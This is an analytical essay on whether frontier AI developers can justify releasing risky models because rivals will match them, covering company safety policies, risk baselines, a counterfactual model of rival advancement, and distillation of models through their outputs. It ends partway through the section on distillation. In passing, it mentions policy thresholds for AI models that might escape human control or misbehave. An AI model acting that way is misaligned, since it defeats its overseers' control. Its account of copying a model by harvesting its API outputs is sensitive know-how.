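# Do Rival AI Models Depend on the Leader's Release? Distillation, Imitation and the "Someone Else Will Build It" Argument

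## The argument that a rival will release the same capability anyway

AI developers use the "someone else will build it" argument to justify releasing a risky model, or guarding it less strictly than they otherwise would. Suppose a developer has a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer would lose money and influence by holding it back. If a competitor is about to offer something equally capable with weaker protection, holding the model back also seems to protect nobody, because anyone who wants the dangerous help can get it from the competitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the largest AI developers, have each written a version of this reasoning into their safety policies.

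Critics reply that the leader is often partly responsible for the rival's model. AI companies train models on one another's outputs, copy one another's methods, and start projects because another company has shown that a result is achievable. The dispute is therefore about how much earlier a rival's model arrives because of the leader's release. Here, "leader" means the developer that first has a given capability, whichever company that is, and "rival" means any other developer in the comparison.

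### How developers decide that a model needs strict safeguards

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published a policy for severe risks, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. Most of these policies use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and call for new precautions, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve of the policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

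OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve AI. Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly strengthen existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that open an unprecedented route. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

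OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and during development as well for a model rated Critical. Safeguards limit misuse or theft of a model. They include training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs, checking who gets access, and securing its trained parameters (the "weights"). OpenAI announced its first Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company released Astra broadly, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened.

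So crossing a threshold triggers precautions and seldom a ban, and the precautions cost money. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A developer that bears such a cost while its competitors do not will want to know what the precautions achieve.

### Marginal risk, absolute risk and the choice of baseline

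A developer can assess absolute risk, which is the total amount of risk, or marginal risk, which is the amount a model adds over a baseline state of the world. Developers mostly use marginal risk because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has the data to estimate the total credibly. Marginal risk is easier to measure. For example, a laboratory can give some volunteers a model and others only a search engine, and see which group gets further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that safety policies are especially valuable where a model creates heightened marginal risk and is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

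The trouble is that the answer depends on the baseline, and several are in use.

One baseline for measuring the additional harm from a model is a world without AI. In a footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind explains that its misuse thresholds count additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. A related method compares the model with human performance on the same task.

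A developer can also judge a new model's risk against the AI of a past year. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether the model gives a novice meaningful help beyond unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic uses 2023 in part of its definition of novel weapons production. The advantage of a fixed year is that help to a novice still counts as dangerous even if every model on the market can now provide it.

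A third baseline is the developer's own previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute used this baseline in 2024 to evaluate an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method detects sudden jumps well but tends to miss a gradual rise, because each new model looks only slightly riskier than the last.

The argument depends on the fourth, a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues find this comparison unusual outside AI. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that another airline had killed more people. The nearest precedent they offer is from biosecurity, where people sometimes reason that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already do. However, those laboratories operate under much stricter oversight than AI developers.

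The risk attributed to a model can depend heavily on the baseline, as an invented example shows. The yearly chance of a certain kind of biological attack is 1.0 per cent in a world without AI, and it rises to 3.0 per cent when a rival releases a capable, weakly guarded model. The leader then releases an equally capable, weakly guarded model, which raises the absolute risk to 3.2 per cent because a few attackers find it who would never have found the rival's. Compared with a world without AI, the leader's model accounts for up to 2.2 percentage points of risk, but it adds only 0.2 points to the risk already created by the rival's model. Strict safeguards on the leader's model would remove those 0.2 points and leave the risk at 3.0 per cent. If the leader had been alone in the market, the same safeguards would have prevented a rise of 2 points.

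### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A rival already has, or will soon have, a model with the same dangerous capability as the leader's.
2. The rival guards its model less strictly, so people who want to do harm can use or steal that one.
3. The leader's restraint, whether it takes the form of delay or of strict safeguards, therefore removes little of the total risk.
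4. Restraint costs the leader something that matters, such as revenue, time, or a say in how the technology develops.
5. So the leader does better to release the model, or to relax its safeguards, than to hold back alone.

The first premise contains two claims, that a rival already has the capability and that it soon will. The first can be checked by observation, at least in principle, but the second is a forecast, and a company can easily bias a forecast about its competitors in its own favour. Companies differ on which of the two claims they accept in their policies.

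The third premise follows from the first two, but the argument is strongest for deliberate misuse and theft of weights. A terrorist or a thief can pick whichever model is easiest to misuse or steal. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot did not pick it for its weak safeguards, so relaxing safeguards on a second chatbot exposes more people to harm.

The fourth premise rarely appears in its commercial form. Williams and colleagues note that companies may fear that strict safeguards would put them at a competitive disadvantage, but that none gives this reason in its policy.

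### Where company policies rely on it

Anthropic has rewritten its competitor clause more than any other company, and the changes follow a clear direction. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, made one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but only in consultation with governments. An example would be if a clearly bad actor were scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI itself would help to stop it.

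In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the trigger. It could now lower its own requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk for the world, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In exchange it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The clause was still in version 2.2, of May 2025, but as an exception to a promise about absolute risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels", whatever other developers do.

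Version 3.0, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and this time Anthropic gave up the promise itself. The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic commits unconditionally only to the first. It amended the policy four times by July, and its record of the amendments lists no change to this reasoning. The first amendment, in April, made explicit that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit.

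Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) calls this argument "marginal risk analysis", which means arguing that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may use such an analysis to justify going ahead even if it judges that the absolute risk from systems like its own, across the industry, is high. Its Risk Report, a public assessment issued every three to six months, must then describe how its models and protections compare with those of competitors and how the comparison affected its judgement. The report must also set out the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report in addition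 to the usual approval by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

The emergency exception has become a recognised justification, with more procedure around it. Anthropic has also added commitments that require more caution in some cases, depending on where its competitors stand. If it has, or will imminently have, a model able to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection.

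OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, contained no competitor clause. The second, from April 2025, has a section headed "Marginal risk", which says that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, a stricter test than Anthropic's 2024 wording, under which a rival only had to be on its way to the threshold. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

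Under a less-noticed passage in the same document, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to this step, so rivals' models can affect a routine decision without any public notice that OpenAI has adjusted its standards.

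In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate legal compliance document that still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. In August, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had no clause making its protocols depend on what other developers do. In the second, published in February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". It dropped that sentence in September 2025 but kept the idea in more specific provisions. Under version 3.1, published in April 2026, reviewers deciding whether a model is safe enough to release may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google DeepMind reasons that if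 those models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also lower the recommended level of security for a model's weights when comparable public models have weaker security.

Google DeepMind lists rivals' models as a factor in release decisions about misuse, but not in decisions about models that might automate AI research or escape human control. This fits the argument, because a criminal can switch to another company's model, whereas a competitor's carelessness doesn't make a company's own misbehaving model less dangerous.

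Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 considers competitors' models at an earlier stage than OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Under the framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning one that "would not occur without this particular model". OpenAI and Google DeepMind first judge whether a model is dangerous against a baseline without recent AI, then consider competitors when they choose safeguards. Under Meta's wording, a competitor's model can keep Meta's from reaching the threshold. Taken literally, two equally capable models would both fall below it, since the scenario could occur without either one. How Meta applies the test in practice is unclear.

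Microsoft and Amazon make weaker versions of the same move. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asks about "uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, though those tools may or may not include other companies' models.

### The collective-action case

There is a serious case for these clauses, and Anthropic makes most of it in the introduction to its 2026 policy. Some companies may still use them as excuses.

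For society, the risk that matters is the total from all developers together. If one careful developer stops work to build better protections while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful one falls behind and loses the ability to study the most advanced models and to advance the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. This argument goes further than the third premise above, since it implies that restraint by one company might raise the total risk. Anthropic wrote that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

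Economists call this a collective-action problem. Each developer might prefer that all of them be careful rather than none, but each loses by being careful alone. A one-sided promise does not solve this, though conditional promises or an outside authority that binds everyone might, and on this view a company should put its effort into those. Anthropic's commitment to match competitors who have strong protections is a conditional promise, and its preferred solution is for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers.

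For misuse, a little notation makes the point sharper. Suppose *n* developers have equally capable models, and write *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ for the strength of their safeguards. If attackers know which model is the least guarded and can switch to it at no cost, the risk of misuse depends only on the smallest of these numbers:

*R* = *f*(min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ))

where *f* falls as its argument rises. A developer that is not the weakest can double its safeguards and *R* does not change. It can also relax them, as far as the level of the weakest, and *R* still does not change. This is why OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer is more than a courtesy: below that line, its own model would become the weakest and the risk would rise. Google DeepMind reasons in a similar way about theft. It recommends very high security for models that could fully automate AI research, and adds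 that the whole field must adopt it, because a secure vault at one company is of limited use if the same thing lies unguarded at another. The formula is an idealisation. Attackers may not know about the weaker model or may find it hard to use, which is one of several objections that Williams and colleagues raise.

A company that promises to stop regardless of its competitors, and then does not, misleads everyone who planned around the promise. GovAI concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its assessment of the rewrite, that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that nobody will follow in practice, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

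All of this leaves open where the rivals' models came from. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has a dangerous system and guards it poorly. Google DeepMind looks at which models are publicly available. Anthropic must compare its models with those of its competitors and give its reasons for continuing. None of these steps requires the developer to ask whether its own earlier releases helped the rival, or when the rival would have reached the same capability without that help. In the invented example, the 3.0 per cent stays the same whatever the leader has done or will do. Economists would call this fixed baseline exogenous, and Anthropic assumes it when it uses the word "unavoidably". The argument holds only if rivals' models would exist, with the same abilities and at about the same time, whatever the leader does.

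## What changes if the rival's model depends on the leader's release

A release can change when a rival's model arrives. When it does, part of the risk that the leader attributes to the rival results from the leader's own decision, and a leader that takes the rival's model as given underestimates the risk it has added. A baseline that changes with the leader's choice is a dependent baseline (economists would say endogenous). Measuring the release's effect then requires comparing a world in which the leader releases its model with one in which it does not. The rival's model may well arrive in both worlds, but later if the leader does not release.

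### Two arrival dates

Suppose the rival will have a comparable model in *T*₁ months if the leader releases now, and in *T*₀ months if the leader does not. The advancement, *T*₀ − *T*₁, is the number of months by which the release brings the rival's model forward.

Once the leader has released its model, *T*₀ is the date of something that never happened, so estimating it requires a rule for judging what would have happened without the release. The philosopher David Lewis worked one out in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought of a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it. To judge what would have happened, he kept the past as it was until the event, or just before it, and let only later events change.

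For a release, this means changing nothing before the day of the decision. The rival still has its staff, its chips, its earlier models and whatever it learned from the leader's previous releases. A rival that has copied the leader for years may therefore gain little from one more release, in which case *T*₀ for that release will be close to *T*₁. Measuring the leader's total influence over several years would require starting the comparison earlier.

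Lewis's rule also holds fixed what happened before the release. Suppose cheaper chips made both the leader's model and the rival's possible. The chips came before the release, so removing the release leaves them in place, and the rival's model still arrives on time. Lewis did not allow what he called backtracking, which here would mean reasoning that without the release the chips must have been worse, and that the rival would therefore have failed too.

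### The formula and a worked example

Suppose an analyst counts risk over the *N* months after the decision. The leader's guarded model adds a risk *g* in each of those months, and the rival's model adds a risk *h* in each month after it arrives. With the release, the total is

*gN* + *h*(*N* − *T*₁)

and without it, the total is

*h*(*N* − *T*₀).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the risk that the release adds:

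*gN* + *h*(*T*₀ − *T*₁)

The first term covers harm that people do with the leader's model. The second covers harm from the extra months in which they can misuse the rival's model. A fixed baseline assumes that the leader's choice doesn't affect rivals' models, so it sets *T*₀ equal to *T*₁. The second term is then zero, leaving only *gN*.

In a hypothetical 24-month period, the rival's weakly guarded model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk a month, and the leader's better guarded one adds 0.02. The rival's model arrives after 6 months if the leader releases and after 15 months if it does not. With the release, the leader's model contributes 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 points and the rival's contributes 18 × 0.1 = 1.80, for a total of 2.28. Without it, the rival's model is available for only nine months and the total is 0.90. The release therefore adds 1.38 points. A developer that used a fixed baseline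 would report 0.48, about a third of the increase.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Adding the monthly risks is an approximation that works because they are small. Compounding them instead gives totals of 2.26 and 0.90, which are close to the sums.

In this example, nearly two-thirds of the added risk comes through the rival. The rival's early arrival adds more risk than the leader's own model when the advancement exceeds 4.8 months, the point at which *h* times the advancement equals 0.48. The comparison also depends on the length of the period, because the leader's own contribution grows with every month its model stays available, while the early arrival adds 0.90 points regardless. Over five years, the leader's own model would contribute 1.20 points, more than the early arrival.

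The formula assumes that every month the rival's model is available is equally dangerous. Early months may well be worse, because defenders have had less time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, compares a public release, which gives attackers and defenders the newest model at the same time, with a pre-release to defenders alone, which gives them a one-generation head start. Across five models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, welfare depended on the gap in capability between the two sides, not on the absolute level. The game does not describe copying by a rival, because its attackers gain by using the leader's model directly. But their tools do depend on the leader's decision, so an analysis that held those tools fixed would miss this effect.

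### Rivals that needed no help and rivals that needed a lot

The result depends heavily on *T*₀, the date on which the rival would have arrived unaided. The table below varies only this date. In every row, the rival arrives in month 6 if the leader releases, and the total risk with the release is 2.28 points.

| Rival's arrival without the release (*T*₀) | Advancement in months | Total risk without the release | Risk the release adds | Share of the added risk that comes through the rival |
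|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Month 9 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 38% |
| Month 15 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 65% |
| Month 24 or later | 18 | 0.00 | 2.28 | 79% |

If the leader's release doesn't bring the rival's model forward, the usual "someone else will build it" argument is right. This would be true if, for example, the rival had already trained an equally capable model and set a launch date before the leader disclosed anything. The release then adds only what people do with the leader's own model.

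At the other end is a rival that would not have got there within the two years, or ever. The whole 2.28 points then follows from the release, including 1.80 points from a model that the leader did not build. (For this case a *T*₀ beyond the end of the period counts as 24, because the analyst has stopped counting by then.)

Few rivals are likely to sit at either end. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, give an economic model of partial dependence. A competitor trains its model by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Sen and colleagues compare this competitor with one that does not distil. The second competitor can still build a model, but it pays at least as much for its training data and may get data that teach its model less. In both cases the quality of the competitor's model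 is

*q* = *q*ₘₐₓ − *k*/*n*ᵗ

where *n* is the amount of training data, *q*ₘₐₓ is a ceiling below the quality of the leader's model, *t* is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and *k* is larger when the data are less useful.

Solving the equation for *n* gives the data needed to reach quality *q*: *n* = (*k*/(*q*ₘₐₓ − *q*))^(1/*t*). If *t* is one half and *k* is twice as large without the leader's outputs, the competitor needs four times as much data to reach the same quality. If it gathers data at a steady pace, gathering takes four times as long. So *T*₀ can be much later than *T*₁ and still be finite. Sen and colleagues study prices and profits, and their model doesn't include time, so the step from data to months is added here.

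Their model also allows for the opposite effect. The leader can distil its own model into a cheaper one, which under some conditions drives the rival out of the market. Such a release would delay the rival, so the advancement would be negative.

An analyst who is unsure about *T*₀ can assign probabilities to possible dates and use the average, counting any date after the period ends as month 24. Suppose that, unaided, the rival is equally likely to arrive in month 9 or not to arrive within the period. The average is then month 16.5, the advancement is 10.5 months, and the release adds 0.48 + 1.05 = 1.53 points. Lewis made a similar allowance for chance in the later version of his theory, where an event depends on a cause if it would have been much less likely without the cause, even if it might have happened anyway.

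### Why a comparable rival model does not reveal *T*₀

Someone who finds a comparable rival model on the market six months after the leader's release learns *T*₁ but can't tell from that which of the table's four rows applies.

Statisticians face this difficulty in every study of cause and effect. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* defines a potential outcome as the outcome one would observe if one set an exposure at a certain level. Each patient has one potential outcome with a treatment and another without it, and a doctor sees only one of them. Medical researchers deal with this by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. The AI industry has no untreated group, because every serious rival can see what the leader has released.

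Even a comparison with an untreated group works only if treating one person does not change what happens to another. Statisticians call this condition "no interference". *Extending the sufficient component cause model* illustrates a breach with an imagined trial of cycling. People assigned not to cycle notice that the cyclists seem happier, so they take up running and lose weight as well. This makes the two groups more alike, so cycling seems less effective than it is. A developer that finds little difference between its model and a rival's may likewise underestimate the effect of its own release, if that release helped the rival build its model.

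*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, a review, warns that ignoring such spillover can bias the estimate of an effect. It credits Hudgens and Halloran with first defining measures of spillover. Their measures suit experiments that randomise first by group and then by person within each group. Researchers can then compare untreated people in heavily treated groups with untreated people in other groups. This design can't be used to study AI releases, because researchers can't run several AI industries side by side and have the leader release in only some of them.

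The length of a rival's lag is not enough to establish whether its model depended on the leader's release. A rival that follows after two months may have copied quickly, or it may have been working in parallel all along. Past lags are also not enough to forecast what happens if the leader holds back. Suppose a company expects a rival to catch up within six months because rivals have usually been about six months behind. Those lags come from cases where the leader released its model, so the company has forecast *T*₁. To decide whether to release, it also needs *T*₀, which it cannot estimate from those lags.

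### Fixed baselines in current guidance

Published guidance on marginal risk mostly leaves this problem out. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they use. Both baselines are fixed in the sense used here, since the first excludes rivals' models and the second includes them regardless of how they came about.

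A post-AI baseline can also rise because of the leader. If the leader's last release helped a rival build its model, that model becomes part of the baseline for the leader's next release, which then seems to add less risk. The next decision has to take the rival's model as given, whatever caused it, but nobody has counted it as an effect of the earlier release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may let the total risk from all developers climb undetected.

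*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own existing systems or only its competitors', and whether it should include systems that competitors are expected to build. If it included those expected systems, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. This problem is worse when the rival's model depends on the leader's release, because the leader may release its model because it expects a rival's soon, and the release then helps the rival finish sooner.

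*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) uses a fixed baseline for models whose trained parameters anyone can download. It considers a model's net added risk minimal if the model only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere, and it calls for only lighter measures for releases well below the frontier. The framework concedes that a comparison at the time of release cannot settle how much harm the release might cause downstream. Helping another developer would be one such effect.

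The companies also take rivals' models as given in their policies. But if read strictly, Anthropic's phrase "unavoidably posed by other AI systems" would exclude a risk that Anthropic's own release had caused.

A simple calculation can rest on the same assumption without stating it. In the discussion under *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter calculated the chance of disaster from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The chance was 86.4 per cent with two developers and 89.28 per cent with three, so the third seemed to add less than three points. The figures fit a model in which each developer has an 80 per cent chance of success whatever the others do, and success by anyone brings a 90 per cent chance of disaster. In that model, the first developer adds 72 points. One objection in the discussion was that the calculation leaves out coordination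 between developers and the greater likelihood that someone defects when there are more of them. The commenter agreed that it was too naive. If the third developer's entry changes the other two developers' chances, it can add far more than three points, or less.

### Which act opens which channel

A follower is a rival that reaches the capability later and gains from what the leader disclosed. It can gain from the leader's outputs or methods, or from proof of possibility, which is the knowledge that the capability can be achieved. The leader discloses these through different acts.

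| Channel | What the follower gains | Act that opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers, code and reasoning on which to train its own model | General access, through an app or a paid programming interface |
| Methods | The design of the model and the way the leader trained it | Publication of papers, technical reports or code |
| Proof of possibility | Confidence that the capability is within reach and worth paying for | Announcement, even if nobody outside gets access |

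An ordinary commercial launch opens the first and third channels, and often the second, because companies like to publish something about how their model works. But a leader can also announce a result and keep the model to itself, or publish a method without offering a product.

"Not releasing" therefore covers several scenarios, each with its own *T*₀. To extend the invented example, suppose the rival arrives in month 15 if the leader keeps quiet, in month 11 if the leader announces its result but gives nobody access, and in month 6 after a general launch. The launch brings the rival forward by nine months compared with silence, which adds 1.38 points of risk, and by five months compared with an announcement alone, which adds 0.98. The announcement alone adds 0.40 points compared with silence, even though it gives nobody access to a model they could misuse.

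Closing two channels can delay a follower by more than the sum of the delays from closing each one alone. If a follower could manage with either the leader's outputs or its published methods, closing one would not delay it, but closing both might delay it by half a year. An analyst who studied each channel separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

There is some general evidence that disclosure speeds up technical progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares open phases, when people could see the best solutions so far in real time, with phases without disclosure. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records over the same interval. Records show how fast the best result improves, whoever sets them, so they are only indirect evidence of how soon a follower catches up with a particular leader.

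### Making no difference, and causing harm anyway

Philosophers discussed the "someone else will do it" argument long before AI companies wrote it into their policies. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that another scientist will take the job if he does not. Glover observes that if this is a good excuse, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not excuse, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer. Even so, he finds the argument difficult to refute for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences.

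Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of the act must include the fact that someone equally qualified is waiting to take the job. With that fact included, asking the question leads to the same answer as before.

Glover thinks it more promising to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do useful research instead, and his refusal may lower that work's standing among his colleagues. Glover pays particular attention to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people acting in a certain way repeatedly influences how others act. For example, in a run on a currency, each person who stops buying it makes the next less willing to buy. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, concludes that an action in a spiral does make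 some difference, even if it seems to make none. AI releases would form a spiral if each one brought forward the next company's model.

In the scientist's case, the second scientist takes the job only if the first refuses, so one person's act replaces the other's. A rival AI developer may be building its own model whether or not the leader refuses, and if it depends on the leader, it finishes sooner because the leader went ahead. Replacement makes refusal less effective, but dependence makes it more effective, because refusing also delays the rival. The leader's case also differs from those Kagan (2011) describes, in which a bad result follows if enough people act but no individual's act seems to change it, whatever the others do. If the advancement is positive, one developer's release changes the result by itself.

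Arms sales are a closer parallel. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen examines what he calls the inconsequence argument, which holds that selling weapons to an oppressive regime can be permissible because the regime's victims are no worse off than they would be without the sale. He replies that such sales often do leave the victims worse off. Critics of the AI developers reply similarly. They can accept that a harmless release is permissible, because they dispute that the rival's model would have existed anyway.

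Proof that a rival copied the leader does not by itself settle this dispute, because an act can cause something that would have happened anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example. Two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds fire. If she had not fired, the second would have, so the death did not depend on her shot. She still killed him, and Lewis had to extend his theory to account for this, by tracing a chain of causes from her act through the bullet in flight.

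A leader's release can be a cause of a rival's model without making that model arrive any sooner. Suppose a company trains its model on the leader's outputs and finishes in month 6. Without the release, it would have paid human experts to write the training data, or distilled another company's model, and still finished in month 6. Records of the copying would establish that the company used the leader's outputs. To find how much time the release saved, one would also need to know what the company would have done instead and how long that would have taken.

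A leader's responsibility for harm may not depend on whether its release advanced the rival's model. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has spent a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill even if that one mine had protected him. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, setting aside the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues use the case to warn AI companies that weaken their safeguards because a competitor's are weak, though they do not give a full legal analysis.

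## Training on the leader's outputs

Anyone who can use the leader's model can save its answers and train another model on them. A rival that does this avoids some of the leader's work, and the time it saves is part of the advancement. Engineers devised this method, called distillation, for use inside a single company, where the people training the student model can see everything about the teacher model. A customer sees much less, so the first question is how much less effective distillation is when a rival uses it from outside.

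### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators to move what a large, slow model had learned into a small one that could serve many users cheaply.

A model that sorts images gives every class a score and then turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

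Here *zᵢ* is the score for class *i*, and *T* is a "temperature", normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. If a teacher scores three classes 8, 4 and 1, their probabilities are 98.1, 1.8 and 0.09 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 65, 24 and 11 per cent at a temperature of 4.

The spread is useful because the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers show which things resemble one another, information that an ordinary label lacks. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model will hardly ever mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Raising the temperature makes these small probabilities large enough to affect the student's training.

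The student is trained to minimise a loss, a number that grows as its answers move away from the ones it should give:

*L* = (1 − *λ*) *T*² H(*p*, *q*) + *λ* H(*y*, *q*′)

where H(*a*, *b*) = −Σ *aᵢ* log *bᵢ* measures how badly the probabilities *b* predict the probabilities *a*. In the first term, *p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both at the raised temperature. In the second, *y* is the correct answer and *q*′ is the student's prediction at a temperature of 1. The weight *λ* sets the balance, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the correct answers counted for much less than the teacher's probabilities. The factor *T*² makes up for the high temperature, which weakens the first term's influence on the student by about that much.

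"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment on recognising handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used to train the smaller network. After they corrected a single setting for that digit, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, although it had seen none in training.

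At each step in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) describes the standard version of distillation for these models, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token throughout the training texts. One page of text therefore gives the student several hundred sets of probabilities to copy.

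### What a customer can record

Most commercial interfaces return the text of an answer but not the probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, concludes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 2015 method is impossible through such an interface. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual substitute, in which the customer collects the teacher's written answers and trains the student to predict them like any other text.

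This loses information. In the example above, a student with full access sees all three probabilities at once. A customer who asks once will almost always see only the first option. The customer would have to ask about 55 times on average to see the second option once, and about 1,100 times to see the third.

But the two methods have the same objective at a temperature of 1. As the number of samples grows, the average loss on the teacher's sampled answers approaches H(*p*, *q*). The customer therefore learns the same thing more slowly and with more noise, and can partly make up for that by collecting more samples.

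A customer can also ask for worked reasoning, which teaches the student the steps as well as the answer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes training small open models on frontier models' reasoning as routine. For an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, the equivalent is a transcript of the whole task, including the mistakes and how the agent recovered from them. Lambert thinks Claude's outputs are more useful for this purpose than those of earlier versions, because no other model handles such tasks quite as well. He expected that advantage to shrink within months.

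The teacher can also help in ways that give the student no answers to copy. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert distinguishes transferring a particular skill, such as coding, from using a strong model as a "data engine", which might judge which of two answers is better, check results during training, or clean existing data. Such help can be hard to trace. In one of his examples, a developer uses a GPT model to write training data for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text, then trains a new model on the large body of text the small model produces. Lambert leaves open whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT. How much GPT advanced the developer depends less on that label than on how long the developer would have needed to get equally clean text another way.

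### How much transfers

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well enough to impress human raters but closed little of the accuracy gap with ChatGPT. Since then, developers have started from stronger base models and trained them on step-by-step reasoning.

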